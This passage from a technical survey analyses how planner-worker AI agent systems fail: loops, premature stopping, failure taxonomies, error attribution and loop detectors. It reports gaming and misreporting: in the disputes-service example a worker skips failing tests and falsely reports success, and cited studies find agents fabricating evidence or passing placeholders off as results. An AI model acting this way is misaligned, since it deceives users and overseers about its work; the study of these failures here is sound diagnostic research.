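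In the Consistent Plan-Act method, the planner and worker each fill in the same short form about the current screen before the worker acts. In Sokoban, they record the numbers of boxes, targets, and boxes on targets, and what lies on each side of the player. Ordinary software compares the answers. If they differ, it pauses the game and shows both agents the conflicting entries without marking either as correct. The agents then look at the screen again and can revise the subgoal or the action, for up to three rounds.

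At least one such mismatch occurred in 85% of the failed runs, but also in 83% of the runs in which the worker had followed every subgoal. Because mismatches were common in general, the 85% figure doesn't show that they caused the failures. Results with and without the correction are better evidence of their effect.

| Planner and worker | Task | Planner's model alone | Pair | Pair comparing beliefs |
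|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Sokoban | 95.4% | 84.2% | 95.4% |
| | MiniGrid | 60.0% | 33.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra | Sokoban | 83.8% | 75.1% | 86.6% |
| | MiniGrid | 54.5% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 | Sokoban | 68.9% | 57.7% | 65.8% |
| | MiniGrid | 42.3% | 28.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | Sokoban | 22.6% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| | MiniGrid | 22.8% | 13.9% | 13.5% |

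Comparing beliefs raised success in seven of the eight rows, but in most of them it recovered only part of the success the pair had lost by having a weaker model take the actions. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles, comparing beliefs raised success on Sokoban from 79.4% to 92.1%, above the 83.8% that the model reached alone.

The ablations used GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as worker. When a mismatch triggered only a general request to look again, success rose from 75.1% to 83.2% on Sokoban and from 38.6% to 45.7% on MiniGrid. Naming the conflicting entries raised it further, to 86.6% and 54.4%. Letting only the worker revise its answers gave similar success rates but resolved 38% of the Sokoban mismatches, compared with 98% when both could revise. Drawing fresh answers without any feedback did not help. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from prompting a second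 look when there is a mismatch, and that naming the conflict adds more on MiniGrid than on Sokoban.

Across four game environments, the method generated about 36% more tokens per run than an ordinary planner and worker, while making slightly fewer model calls. On 361 desktop tasks, it raised the full-success rate by only about one percentage point. A form with four entries may describe a box puzzle well but capture little of what matters in a spreadsheet.

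Li and colleagues acknowledge that two agents can agree and both be wrong, and they measured this in small models they had trained to discuss mismatches. On Sokoban, discussion increased correct agreement by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, but also agreement on a wrong answer by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Between a fifth and about a third of the resolved disagreements thus ended in a shared mistake. The comparison also doesn't show whether a subgoal is possible, or whether reaching it would help with the overall task.

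In the payment migration, the form would need an entry for time zones, and the planner would have to read the same code as the worker. If the planner read only handoff reports, it would fill in the form from what the worker had told it, so its answers would usually match the worker's. The software would also have to compare the form for the charges service with the one for payouts, because the conflict in the example is between two workers.

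## Loops, stalls and early stopping

In the time zone example, the planner never detects the error. A planner can also detect that a subtask has failed and still keep assigning it, or accept a false report of success and end the run with work left to do. Both errors can start with a summary that leaves out what happened inside a subtask.

### How a summary leads to a loop

Suppose the planner for the payment migration reads only a summary, which a model updates after each subtask. The migration has reached the refunds service, and the new library can only refund payments in full.

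| Cycle | Subtask | What the worker does | Summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the refunds service | B replaces each partial refund with a full refund and a new charge. The tests pass, but responses now contain two payment numbers, which breaks the public interface, so B undoes the change. | "Refunds not moved yet. Partial refunds need more work." |
| 2 | Get partial refunds working | C has the same idea, finds the same problem and undoes the change. | "Refunds not moved yet. Partial refunds need more work." |
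| 3 | Get partial refunds working | A does the same. | "Refunds not moved yet. Partial refunds need more work." |

B's handoff report may have explained all of this. But the summariser records the state of the service, which hasn't changed, and leaves out B's attempt because it left no code. The phrase "need more work" may do more harm than omitting the attempt, since it suggests another try could succeed.

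In the earlier notation, where $S'$ updates the previous summary, the loop is a summary that reproduces itself:

$$S'\bigl(m,\; W(\pi(g, p, m))\bigr) = m.$$

The goal, the plan and the summary are the same as before, so nothing in the planner's input favors a different choice. Models choose with some randomness, which usually ends the loop eventually. If the planner orders the failed subtask with probability $q$ each time it reads the summary, it does so $q/(1-q)$ times on average before it tries something else. At $q = 0.8$, that is four times. If a precise record of the failure lowers $q$ to 0.1, it is about 0.1 times. Such a record would name the approach, why it failed and what would have to change before a retry makes sense, much like the FAIL entries in DeLM.

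Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, describe both parts of this mechanism in agents that diagnose computer outages. The agents have to summarise their findings before they know which ones will matter, and they often repeat failed tool calls without correcting them. The study doesn't test whether the first problem causes the second, but one could do so by restarting a planner many times from the same point and including the failed attempt in the summary in only half of the runs.

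### When a report of success ends the run

The disputes service also issues partial refunds. Its worker can't get them to work with the new library, so it marks the failing tests as skipped, leaves the refund code on the old library and reports "disputes moved, all tests pass". This is the last of the 12 services, so the planner tells the user the migration is finished. The user deletes the old library, and partial refunds stop working.

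A planner that continues after the work is done wastes a subtask, but if it stops too early, it has no later step in which to correct the mistake. Frequent checks make early stopping more likely. If a planner checks after each of 60 steps whether the job is done, and wrongly answers yes 1% of the time, it stops early in 45% of runs. A second check helps little if it relies on the same summary.

*CodeTracer* (2026) compared coding agents across 15 combinations of model and agent program. It found that on tasks none of the models could solve, the agents often didn't acknowledge failure. They made up evidence, presented placeholder output as real results, or stopped early after getting stuck in a loop. A planner that reads only the final report may mistake any of these for success.

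Measures against early stopping can make agents run too long. In Xia and colleagues' web searches, GLM-4.7 almost never gave up when compaction was used, but many runs instead reached a limit without an answer.

### Failure modes in annotated traces

The most widely used count of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One, and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. Expert annotators first read a smaller set of traces without fixed categories. They then labelled the same traces independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed, until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance:

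$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree on 94% of decisions. A language model then labelled the full collection, so the rates also depend on that model's judgement.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
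| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | 0.8% |
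| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The rates add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. Step repetition accounts for 15.7% of those failures, but the share of runs with a repetition could be much higher, because one run can have several labels.

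Step repetition, unawareness of when to stop and premature termination make up 34.3% of the labels. Agents failed to recognise the end of a task twice as often as they stopped too soon. Lost history makes up 2.8%, which may be an undercount because an annotator can apply that label only when the loss is visible. In the refunds example, the trace shows three workers doing the same thing, so an annotator would probably label it step repetition even though the cause was a missing record.

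These figures are dated because the systems ran on GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation models. They also come from systems whose agents share a planner and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition and lost history, as MAST defines them, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. The payment migration has a planner and a shared repository, so MAST fits it fairly well.

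Jha and colleagues present 14 percentages as rates in their own traces, but all 14 are identical to MAST's. They must have come from MAST, so they don't confirm its findings.

Newer counts use different categories or kinds of task. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, examined 648 cases in which a model failed the same task in all three attempts. In 14.2% of them, the agent declared the task complete without attempting some of the required steps. The most common failure, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs of agents that could consult stronger models. It reports that verification failures remained common on software tasks regardless of how the system arranged the consultation.

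### Repetition in successful runs

Learning which behaviours go with failure requires labelling successful runs as well as failed ones. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled both kinds among 310 traces of a single agent, built with Codex, diagnosing simulated outages. Jha and colleagues report further figures for the same three models.

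| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of root causes found | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs with lost history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. If half of its runs fail, a run with a repetition has a 45% chance of failing, slightly below average, compared with 83% for a run with an incorrect verification. The frequency of repetition therefore doesn't show that it causes failure. Sebin and colleagues point out that an agent may have to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering, and suggest that Gemini sometimes failed because it repeated steps too little.

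However, Jha and colleagues found no productive repetition among duplicate tool calls. Nearly all the duplicates came from agents retrying a failed call without fixing it, and duplicates made up about 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's calls. The two accounts may be compatible, since MAST's label covers whole steps as well as exact calls. Even so, a rate that combines useful checks with futile retries is a poor measure of how often either occurs.

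Incorrect verification separates successful runs from failed ones better, but partly by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it has verified incorrectly, whatever caused the mistake. Sebin and colleagues list this mode as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. "Recoverable" fits the figures better, because half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained an incorrect verification.

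Kimi K2 had more trouble with stopping. Premature termination was apparently 46 percentage points more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones, and unawareness of termination conditions was 43 points more common. The same model can therefore stop too early in some runs and continue too long in others, and making it more reluctant to stop would address only the early stopping.

For such failures, Sebin and colleagues recommend changing the system instead of the prompt. They cite earlier tests in which better prompts improved performance by at most 15.6%, while structural changes improved it by up to 53%. One structural change added an agent that regularly summarised the situation for the others, and another used ordinary software to enforce when to stop. These are the best results for each approach, so the typical difference may be smaller.

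### Errors that a group fails to correct

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a related taxonomy for debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers over several rounds. The taxonomy is based on 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, and its six broad categories include failures of reasoning, consensus and recovery. Before seeing it, human annotators described the errors in 200 of the debates in their own words, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its specific labels.

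The comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is the most useful part.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Agents made reasoning errors equally often in successful and failed debates, but they usually didn't correct them in the failed ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a debate is more likely to succeed if the agents correct their errors. Grouping debates by their initial majority avoids this problem. When most agents began with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one only 34% of the time, and when most began with the right answer, the group ended with a wrong one 9% of the time.

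A planner that stops because several workers' reports agree resembles debating agents that reach consensus prematurely, but debating agents see each other's answers, whereas a planner's workers often don't. Pitre and colleagues did not study planners, shared files or long tasks, and they used open models, some quite small.

### Why the decisive error is hard to find

Counting labels doesn't tell a developer which step to repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, among them Magentic-One. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. For agent $i$ acting at step $t$,

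$$\Delta_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run failed but succeeds once step } t \text{ is corrected,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. In the refunds loop, the run might have succeeded with a better summary after the first cycle, or with a different choice by the planner in the second or third. The summary came earlier, so it is the error that counts. But one could go back further and blame the first plan, which assumed that the new library could do everything the old one did.

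The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues specify that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this adjustment also repairs every later mistake, so even a harmless early slip could count as decisive. If the later mistakes stay in place, a run with two independent fatal errors has no decisive error, because fixing either one leaves the other.

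The annotators had to judge what would have happened with corrections, without rerunning the logs. To do this, they sometimes visited the websites that an agent had used. Three experts spent 84 hours on 184 annotations, or about 27 minutes for each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. With GPT-4o as judge, the three basic methods found the exact step in at most 8.8% of the Magentic-One logs, which had up to 130 steps, compared with 4.2% for random choice. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked best for finding the step. The whole-log method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which is often close enough for a developer. Results from every method matched the annotators' finding that WebSurfer made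 more decisive errors overall than any other agent, so the methods can still show which worker needs attention even when their answers about single runs are unreliable.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In the *AgentSoV* experiments, GPT-5.5 missed the exact step in most cases. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared several current models and a person on 30 failed runs and 10 decoys. Claude Opus 5.5 chose exactly the same answer as GPT-5.5 in 19 of the 40 cases and as GPT-6 Astra in only eight. The person agreed with Claude on 15 of the 30 failed runs and found no mistake in seven. Low scores may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about which step was the mistake.

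A stricter procedure seems to help annotators agree. *CodeTracer*'s annotators started from the failing test and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the error. Two annotators, working independently, reached a kappa of 0.73 on the critical step. Agreement is easier on coding tasks because a failing test gives everyone the same place to start. The loop over refunds has no such starting point, since each worker undid its change.

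### Failures with several linked errors

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, drop the search for a single culprit. Their method identifies all the errors in a trace and uses the links between types of error to find ones it would otherwise miss. It first looks for pairs in which error $A$ usually comes before error $B$ and makes $B$ more likely:

$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A) > 0.$$

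Such a link could still be a coincidence, or a third error could cause both. EDGE therefore tests selected links by having a model repair $A$ in a real trace and then regenerating the agent's later reasoning. The link passes if $B$ then appears less often. One link that passed runs from a mismatch between reasoning and action to premature termination. In the disputes service, for example, a planner might reason that it should check for skipped tests, then declare the job finished without assigning that check.

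When EDGE analyses a new trace, a model first lists the errors it finds. The system then looks up which errors often follow those and prompts the model to search for them. On traces of agents answering GAIA questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 33.5% to 42.1%. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model finds. On software tasks, the score rose from 26.7% to 39.0%.

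Identifying both an error's type and its location remained much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the two together was 15.3% on the GAIA traces and 2.0% on the software traces. The links indicate what to look for but not where, and on GAIA its accuracy on location alone fell from 35.7% to 30.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score on those traces also fell, from 37.1% to 30.3%, so the added links can mislead a model.

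Hou and colleagues built the main set of links from the same traces they used for evaluation, which could have inflated the gains. When they held back 25 of the traces, the two models they tried still improved, by 8.4 and 2.4 points. The repair test has a narrower limitation because it keeps all tool results unchanged. If the repair changes a worker's query to the library's manual, the worker still receives the old answer. The test can therefore detect errors that spread through an agent's reasoning, but not those that spread through what it looks up next.

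### What each loop detector misses

A running system needs a way to detect a loop or a false finish that takes little compute and leaves time to act, since an analysis of its trace would come too late.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching repeated calls | A worker that keeps running the same command | Three workers that write the same workaround differently | It interrupts a worker that reruns tests after a repair |
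| Matching calls and results | A command that keeps failing in the same way | The same workaround, and output that includes the time | It interrupts a worker waiting for a service to start |
| Stall counter | Steps that the planner recognises as unproductive | Steps that the planner mistakes for progress | It abandons slow but useful work |
| Step or token budget | Any loop, eventually | A run that stops too early | It cuts off the refunds service, which takes longest |
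| Separate judge | Rephrased loops and false reports of success | Anything missing from the record it reads | It rejects a justified second attempt |
| Fresh start | Loops that an old context keeps going | Loops that start from the summary | It discards useful findings |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simplest rule, which reports a loop when the same call, with the same arguments, appears twice within a window of $W$ steps. This would flag an agent that runs a test suite, repairs the code and runs the suite again. *DeLoop* (2026) avoids that mistake by also comparing what the agent gets back. It counts a step as a repeat only if the pair

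$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

has occurred before, where $\kappa(a_t)$ is the call in a standard format (not Cohen's kappa) and $o_t$ is the result. In its example, an agent counting groups of servers runs the same search three times without marking the server it has found, so it keeps getting the same coordinates.

Comparing results is clearly better, but an unchanged result can still be informative. If a worker checks a service every minute and the error count stays at zero, the later readings are evidence that the repair has held. Both rules also apply only to single calls, so they can miss the refunds loop, where the three workers may never make the same call because each writes its own version of the workaround. To catch that loop, a detector would have to compare the subtasks the planner assigns and match those that differ only in wording.

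Stall counters can work at that level, but they depend on the planner's judgement, as Magentic-One's repeated failed searches showed. Jha and colleagues move the decision to stop into ordinary software. A model judges whether each component of a computer system caused an outage, and may change its verdict when it receives new information about neighbouring components. If the verdict on one component changes more than a set number of times, the software marks that component as undecided. With a limit of $k$ changes and $n$ components, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to $kn$, so the run has to end. This catches an agent that alternates between two answers, but the component marked as undecided could still be the one that caused the outage.

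A budget is the best last resort because it needs no judgement, but some developers leave it out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects, flagged 74 loops as having no effective limit, and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The scanner therefore raised few false alarms, but this doesn't show how many loops it missed.

Choosing the right budget is harder. In results on Hugging Face for ITBench-AA, a set of 59 outage-diagnosis tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Longer runs evidently don't guarantee better answers, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini would have done better with fewer turns. In the payment migration, a separate budget for each service would at least keep the refunds service from using up what the other 11 need.

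Only a judge can catch both loops and early stops, and only if it has more information than the planner. Sebin and colleagues therefore advise developers to require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish. For the disputes service, software could count the skipped tests and search the code for calls to the old library.

Pitre and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of several warning methods, but they tested them on debates between agents. They tried to predict premature consensus one round before it began. A simple rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of cases, but only 45% of its warnings were right. A language model acting as judge caught 46% of cases, and 46% of its warnings were right. A small trained model, which tracked changes in the agents' answers and confidence but didn't read their messages, caught 69%, and 60% of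 its warnings were right. Its overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 56% for never giving a warning and 53% for the judge. For failed recovery after a disagreement, the trained model beat never warning by only three points, so not every kind of failure has a usable warning signal.

A fresh start removes failed attempts that clutter an agent's context, and Cursor found that its early swarms needed such restarts. Restarting workers doesn't fix the refunds loop, because every worker there already starts fresh and the planner's summary causes the repetition. If the system clears the planner's context too, the planner may lose the record that the service caused trouble. The restart has to carry over a list of failed approaches that workers can add to but a summariser can't rewrite.

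After a detector fires, the system has to decide how to respond. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent that can't finish should report what it has completed, explain what stopped it, suggest a way forward and save its state so the work can resume. The payment planner would hand over the 10 finished services and tell the user that refunds and disputes need either the old library or a change to their public interfaces.
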